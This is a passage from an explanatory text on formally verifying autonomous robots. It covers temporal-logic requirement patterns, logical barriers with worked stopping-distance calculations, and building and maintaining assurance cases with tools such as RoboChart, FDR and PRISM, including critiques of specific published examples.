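Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the robot must stay out of the office until it has reached the kitchen.

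Menghi and colleagues call the first formula a "sequenced visit" and the second an "ordered visit". Both belong to their catalogue of 22 patterns, based on 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature. The patterns cover movement, avoidance of places or events, and reactions to events. Each has an English description and a template in temporal logic. Developers can combine patterns in structured English using the team's tool, PsALM, which generates the formula for a planner or model checker.

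The team tested the catalogue on 436 requirements written in English, nearly all from existing robot applications, and judged that the patterns could express 370 of them. Two of the researchers independently chose patterns for each requirement, but they chose the same ones for only 112 of the 370. For another 102, at least one researcher found the English ambiguous. For the remaining 156, they chose different patterns although neither saw any ambiguity. Even people who know the catalogue well can therefore read the same sentence differently without noticing. The patterns help by exposing these disagreements, but somebody still has to ask the client what the sentence meant.

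Menghi and colleagues also report that the catalogue covers 1,154 of 1,251 existing formal specifications, or 92 per cent. The original patterns matched only 424 of the 1,216 specifications in the main collection. The team reached the higher figure by adding new variants, rewriting formulas that referred to the past, and counting simple statements about the starting state. They measured coverage on the same examples they had used to extend the catalogue.

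There is better evidence that the templates match their descriptions. The team inspected each template by hand and tested combinations of patterns in 12 randomly generated buildings. Real robots also carried out missions developed with two companies, Bosch and PAL Robotics. The catalogue doesn't cover deadlines, detailed spatial relations or probabilities, so it can't express "reach the office within two minutes".

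Researchers are still extending and using the patterns. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) adds patterns for space robots. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) use patterns to translate a person's instructions into temporal logic, with the translation running on the robot itself. Their software checks the instructions against fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a certain place, and fills in the matching templates, so the output is always a valid formula.

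According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), leading language models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90 per cent of the time but often fail to capture the intended meaning. Patterns do not remove this risk. Schön and colleagues translate "visit street 5, then house 4" with the sequenced-visit formula, which allows the robot to go to house 4 first. That may be what the user wants, but the translator does not confirm it with them.

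### Where to put a logical barrier

Recipe 5 adds a logical barrier, a software limit on a robot's movements or decisions. Luckcuck recommends it in addition to a physical barrier such as a wall or cage. The software stops the robot before it reaches the wall, and the wall is there in case the software fails.

Geofences and barrier certificates are easy to confuse with logical barriers. A geofence is one kind of logical barrier, which keeps a vehicle or robot inside a predefined area. A barrier certificate is a mathematical argument that a model of a system never enters an unsafe region. It consists of a function of the system's state that is zero or less in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and that never increases as the system moves, so the system can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one. The certificate can show that a controller respects a barrier, provided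 that the model is accurate, but it doesn't enforce the barrier itself.

Luckcuck describes two ways to implement a logical barrier. In one, a runtime monitor watches the robot and intervenes when the robot reaches the barrier. This works with any kind of AI, but the monitor must be able to intercept commands, as in Recipe 2, and it takes time to react. In the other, developers build the restriction into the decision-maker and verify, as in Recipe 1, that it never chooses to cross the barrier. This adds no delay during operation but requires a decision-maker that people can inspect.

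The monitor's delay affects where the line should go. As with the driverless car in Recipe 2, the robot needs room for both the delay and the braking. At speed v, with a delay of t seconds and a braking rate b, the line must be at least

d = vt + v²/2b

from the hazard. Take a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it needs 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres. With a delay of 0.7 seconds, about what Predictive Varanus took per event on its largest test model, it needs 1.7 metres. A slow monitor could thus cost a robot half a metre of working space along every wall.

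This calculation assumes a constant speed until the robot brakes. If the robot can still accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared during the 0.2-second delay, it reaches 1.1 metres per second and needs about 1.42 metres, so a line at 1.2 metres would be too close. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) allowed for details such as reaction delays, inaccurate sensors and imperfect brakes in their proofs about obstacle avoidance. They used symbols for speeds and braking rates, so a developer can insert a specific robot's figures. The guarantee holds only "as long as the robot fits to the model".

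A barrier against a decision can be easier to enforce than a barrier in space. If a hospital robot must never dispense more than a certain dose, a monitor can block any command that exceeds it without calculating a stopping distance.

### Crossing the line by accident

Luckcuck points out that a robot might cross a barrier without choosing to. Suppose the robot above drives onto a wet patch and slides over the line. The proof that the verified decision-maker never chooses to cross is still valid, but it doesn't rule out sliding across. A monitor that tracks the robot's position will detect the crossing and apply the brakes. But if the wet floor reduces braking to 0.1 metres per second squared, the robot needs 5.2 metres to stop, so it passes the 1.2-metre margin and hits the wall.

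A positioning error is worse, because a monitor that uses the robot's wrong position estimate won't detect the crossing. As with the false sensor readings in Recipe 1, the monitor needs a second source of data, such as a light beam across the boundary.

Luckcuck recommends combining the monitor with the verified decision-maker. This is sensible, because the monitor can catch many accidental crossings and the verified decision-maker should rarely need it. But neither can make up for poor grip. He also suggests logical barriers for places where a physical barrier is impossible. Nothing else will stop the robot there, so the margin has to allow for the worst floor it might meet.

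The developers also need to decide what happens after the robot crosses the barrier. A monitor that blocks all movement beyond the barrier will leave the robot stranded there, perhaps in the path of a forklift. The robot needs a fallback task for returning or shutting down safely, with a pre-condition that allows the task to start outside the barrier.

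## From verification results to assurance evidence

A developer who follows the recipes ends up with proofs, model checking results and monitor logs, but a regulator has to decide whether the whole system may go into service. Engineers connect these results to that decision with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as "the control system is acceptably safe to operate", and divides it into narrower claims until a specific piece of assurance evidence, such as a verification result or a test report, can support each one. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has different shapes for claims, assumptions and evidence. According to the UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, assurance provides confidence but does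 not guarantee safety.

### From a fire hazard to a claim

Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, describe an industrial painting robot that charges paint particles with high voltage. This improves the painting, but a spark could ignite paint in the air. One of their requirements leads from that hazard to a claim in an assurance case:

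| Step | Painting robot |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A high-voltage spark starts a fire |
| Possible cause in the software | The controller keeps requesting high voltage after its 24-volt supply fails |
| Safety requirement | The controller sets the requested voltage to 0 when the 24-volt supply is off |
| Formal property | After a "power off" event, nothing except another "power off" may happen before the controller requests 0 volts |
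| Verification result | The model checker FDR reports whether every sequence of events in the model obeys the property |
| Claim | The software meets the safety requirement, as model checking has verified |

A regulator can trace these steps back from any result to the hazard it addresses. If a later version of the controller fails the check, the engineers can also see which claim is no longer supported.

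### Licences for software

Luckcuck's remarks about regulators are spread through the recipes and the sections before them, and the paper contains no worked assurance case. He advises developers choosing an AI technique to consider what evidence they will need. For a neural network, they should state exactly which correctness properties they assessed and how. He considers runtime checks strong evidence because they cover more realistic conditions, and he suggests a logical barrier could give people enough confidence to allow field tests. He also recommends concentrating formal methods on the most safety-critical components, so developers don't have to verify the entire system.

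Luckcuck comes closest to an overall scheme when he draws a comparison with the driving licence. The skills in a driving test are also some of the requirements for software that drives a car. Developers could formalise these requirements and check, before the car goes on the road, that the software never chooses to break them, except where people would expect a human driver to break them. A monitor would check the car against the same specification during use, and the car could lose its "licence" if it stopped meeting the requirements.

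The comparison is awkward because a person who loses a licence is one driver, but 50,000 cars may run the same software. Luckcuck does not discuss this. A software fault in one car is a reason to suspend them all, but a broken sensor may be a reason to suspend only that car. The authority therefore needs records that distinguish the two kinds of fault. In another context, Luckcuck mentions a suitable device, an "ethical black box" that stores sensor input and the system's internal state.

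A driving test also leaves out many abilities that examiners can assume people have. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Michael Fisher and colleagues propose deriving requirements for an autonomous system from the way people qualify for the same job, then adding the abilities that nobody tests. For instance, a pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and may notice an unfamiliar vibration that means trouble. Some tests also need replacing. A written exam works for people because they can't memorise everything, but software could memorise all the answers without being able to apply them.

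The framework divides decisions into three layers. Reactions are low-level control, as in an autopilot. Rules cover normal situations, and principles guide the system when it may have to break a rule. For example, if a failing drone must either cross a geofence around empty land or come down in a populated area, it should cross the geofence and tell air traffic control. A licensing scheme that treated every breach alike would wrongly penalise this decision.

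Fisher and colleagues also ask regulators to be much more explicit about which rules apply, what overall behaviour they expect, which outcomes are unacceptable and how busy the system will be. Without the last of these, an automated air traffic controller could prevent conflicts by grounding every aircraft.

Luckcuck worked on guidance of this kind with the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British nuclear safety regulator. RAIN's *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) is a white paper with seven recommendations for developers. Several match the recipes, including those on verifiable decision-makers, governors for machine learning, clear task definitions and runtime checks. Others go beyond the recipes. Developers should check that a robot's materials can withstand radiation, and their hazard assessment should include ethical hazards such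 as hidden bias in training data. They should also be able to trace each requirement through design and development into the finished system, as the painting robot's table does on a small scale.

In his slides *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck (2022) presents the white paper, which is not a regulation, as a basis for further consultation. In *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) went further and asked regulators and policymakers to set and enforce minimum standards of transparency and verification in every sector that uses autonomous systems.

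### Four premises behind "verified, so safe enough"

An engineer who argues that a system is safe enough because it passed formal verification relies on at least four premises:

1. The specification states the right requirements.
2. The model matches the system.
3. The assumptions about the environment hold.
4. The verification tool is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true.

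The painting robot shows how a specification can leave out part of a requirement. FDR checks that the controller does nothing else before it requests 0 volts, but this kind of check can't establish that the controller ever makes the request. A controller that froze when the power failed, with the requested voltage still high, would pass because it would do nothing forbidden. A deadlock check would catch the freeze, but the four checks that Yan and colleagues list for this robot do not include one.

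Developers can test a specification by planting a fault and seeing whether the check fails, as the team behind the pilotless aircraft did. They can also review it with people who know the hazards. Formalising often helps with this, as it did when Luckcuck found a gap in the safety design for MASCOT. But an assurance case usually also assumes that its list of hazards is complete, and a model checker can't confirm that.

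The second premise was a problem in the debris-grasping study that Farrell and colleagues describe. The researchers modelled the architecture of an existing system, wrote its requirements in restricted English with the tool FRET, and proved properties with the program verifier Dafny. Physical tests still exposed limitations that had not appeared in the simulation.

Developers can narrow this gap by verifying the program itself, as AJPF does, or by generating the program from a verified model. They can also check the running system against the model, as Varanus does. The first two methods cover only software. A monitor can also detect that a gripper has slipped, if it has a suitable sensor, but by then the debris may be drifting away.

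Assumptions about the environment can fail even when the model describes the robot perfectly. Farrell and colleagues give the example of people carrying umbrellas, whom a vision system may rarely have seen in training. The usual response is to limit approval to an operational design domain, a stated set of conditions in which the system should work reliably, and to monitor those conditions. This restriction is sensible and explains why warehouses and closed factories have produced the clearest successes, but it works only for conditions that someone has written down and the system can measure. The system can easily check for rain, for example, but it can't easily tell when its classifier will misread an object.

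The fourth premise is the easiest to defend. A verification tool may contain bugs, but developers can repeat a check with a different tool. Isabelle, a theorem prover, accepts a proof only after a small core program has checked every step, so users need to trust only that core. The software around the tool can also introduce errors, for example when it translates a requirement into a formula. Yan and colleagues compared their automatically generated properties with versions that researchers had previously written by hand, and the verification results matched in every case.

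For the second and third premises, Luckcuck's main reply is to combine methods. He cites corroborative verification and validation, in which a team examines the same system with formal models, simulation and physical experiments and uses the results of each to improve the others. Webster and colleagues applied it to a robot that hands a person the legs of a table they are assembling together. Before the robot lets go, the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure must all be right.

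Suppose formal verification shows that the robot never releases a leg too early in the model, but the robot drops a leg in a physical trial. The team may find that the pressure sensor gives a brief false reading when the person's hand moves. They can add false readings to the model, check it again, and use the simulator to look for other movements that cause them. The first formal check covered every case in the model, but it couldn't find this failure because the model left out false readings.

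Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence if they share a mistake. If the team sets the required grip pressure too low, a release that leaves the person with a poor grip will pass both model checking and simulation. Only trials with a variety of people are likely to expose the error.

### Which premises do cheaper proofs help?

Formal verification requires writing specifications, which Luckcuck called the bottleneck in 2021, and producing proofs. AI can make the proofs much less work for people by writing them for another program to check.

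This helps most with the second premise. Developers often verify a simplified model because proving things about the real program is too much work. If proofs become easy to produce, developers can verify more of the program itself and repeat the verification after every update. Using AI doesn't weaken the fourth premise, because a separate program checks the proofs. A regulator has to trust that checker but not the AI that wrote the proofs.

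The first and third premises gain much less. Many security properties, such as "this program never crashes with a memory error", apply to almost any program, so people can state them once and reuse them. But a property such as "the robot keeps a safe distance from workers" needs a definition of "safe" that depends on the robot's speed, the floor and how people move around it. Exact wording also matters for software, because a proof may cover only inputs up to a certain size, and an assurance case that left out that limit would overstate the result.

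Making proofs easier to produce can still improve a specification indirectly, because a developer can try a draft, see which unexpected behaviours it permits, and revise it the same day. AI can also write the draft, but somebody who understands the hazard still has to decide whether it is right. The specification bottleneck that Luckcuck identified is therefore likely to matter more as proofs get easier, because an assurance case could fill up with valid proofs of whichever properties were easiest to specify.

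### Keeping the argument up to date

A verification result goes out of date when developers change the system. Yan and colleagues automate most of the work of replacing it. Their method uses RoboChart, a language for describing robot software as state machines with an exact mathematical meaning. An engineer writes each requirement using a sentence template, such as "When this event occurs, that event shall also be seen". Software turns the sentence into a formal property, checks it with FDR, Isabelle or PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and attaches the result to the right claim in the assurance case. It also records failures, so the assurance case shows when a claim has lost its support.

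The team tried this on the painting robot and three other systems: a mail robot, a robot that unscrews laptop screens, and an underwater vehicle. For the vehicle, Isabelle proved that a safety component can't deadlock, which FDR could not check directly because the model contains real numbers. Generating the properties and attaching the evidence took less than 0.7 seconds in every case, not counting the verification itself.

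The savings in human effort are less clear. The team estimates that an engineer needs 5 to 10 minutes to fill in a template, compared with 3 to 10 minutes to write the formal property by hand and another one or two to update the assurance case. On these figures the method saves little or no time at first, though engineers don't have to learn the formal notations. It saves time later, when the model changes and the software repeats everything automatically. All four models were small, and the team has not yet tried the method at industrial scale.

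The mail robot also shows that a correct result can give weak support to a claim. The robot serves eight offices and has a battery that holds 20 units of charge. PRISM confirmed, for each office, that the probability of the battery running out there is below 0.5. Each check covered 643,972 states and took about 40 seconds. But a robot with a flat battery is stranded, so it can run out in only one office per run. If the probability were 0.12 in each office, all eight checks would pass, yet the robot would be stranded in

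8 × 0.12 = 0.96

or 96 per cent of runs. Another of the three requirements asks only that at least one possible path exists on which the robot does not get stuck. In the assurance case, these results support the claim that the robot delivers the mail. A reviewer should reject that step, even though every verdict is correct.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for maintaining the assurance argument throughout a system's life. In the framework, developers build the assurance case at design time, monitors update it during operation, and engineers repeat the affected checks after a change. For example, a claim would reopen if confidence in it fell below a threshold such as 0.95. Only the design-time part has been built so far.

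Their example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A safety wrapper intercepts commands to the robot, slowing it down at a warning level of radiation and stopping it at a critical level. The team used FDR to confirm that the wrapper can't deadlock and always responds in the same way to the same events. They also wrote a plugin that reruns PRISM and regenerates the GSN argument whenever somebody saves changes to a properties file. Engineers still have to link the FDR results by hand.

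One of the PRISM properties does not match its description. The description is that "warning-level radiation always triggers entry into Caution mode", the slower mode. The formula is

P≥1 [ F (warning ∧ caution) ]

which means that, with probability 1, the robot will at some moment be in Caution mode during warning-level radiation. In the model, each of at most four moves has roughly an 8 per cent chance of a warning reading, so about seven missions in ten never have one. The formula is therefore false even for a perfect wrapper. A better version would be

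P≥1 [ G (warning → F caution) ]

which requires Caution mode to follow whenever a warning occurs.

The second premise also has a problem. The team's specification for FDR requires the correct speed command to follow each radiation reading. In the PRISM code, the change of mode and the robot's next move are separate steps, and the move can come first, so the robot can drive on at full speed after a warning. Yan and colleagues reduce the risk of such differences by generating the input for both model checkers from one RoboChart model.

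Abeywickrama and colleagues compare their design with AI principles that the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published in 2024, and find that it fits them well. This is their own assessment, and they report none by a regulator.

### Choosing techniques and combining their results

Engineers also have to decide which techniques will produce useful evidence for a particular system. At the 2024 workshop that Luckcuck co-organised, one group rated the case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including risk, how tightly regulated the sector is, and how quickly a person would have to take over. Farrell and colleagues report that all the systems scored 4 or 5 for risk, while regulation scores ranged from 1 to 5.

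The group proposes rating verification techniques on the same characteristics as the systems and comparing the two sets of profiles. Runtime verification, for example, might suit a high-risk system because a monitor can suppress dangerous manoeuvres. But the group rated only the systems, so developers can't yet make the comparison. The group also acknowledges that the scores are subjective. At present they are more useful for describing how systems differ than for choosing a tool.

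A team that uses several verification techniques still has to combine the results. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether different techniques deserve different levels of confidence, whether anyone can calculate an overall figure, and how formal and informal results can support one defensible argument. They also ask how a team can be sure that two techniques have checked the same property. In the debris-grasping study, for example, some requirements concern the choice of a good grasping point and others concern where the gripper makes contact. A proof that the software chooses well and a log showing that the gripper touched the right place might both appear under the claim "the robot grasps debris correctly", but the proof doesn't show that the arm reaches the chosen point, and the log covers only recorded attempts.
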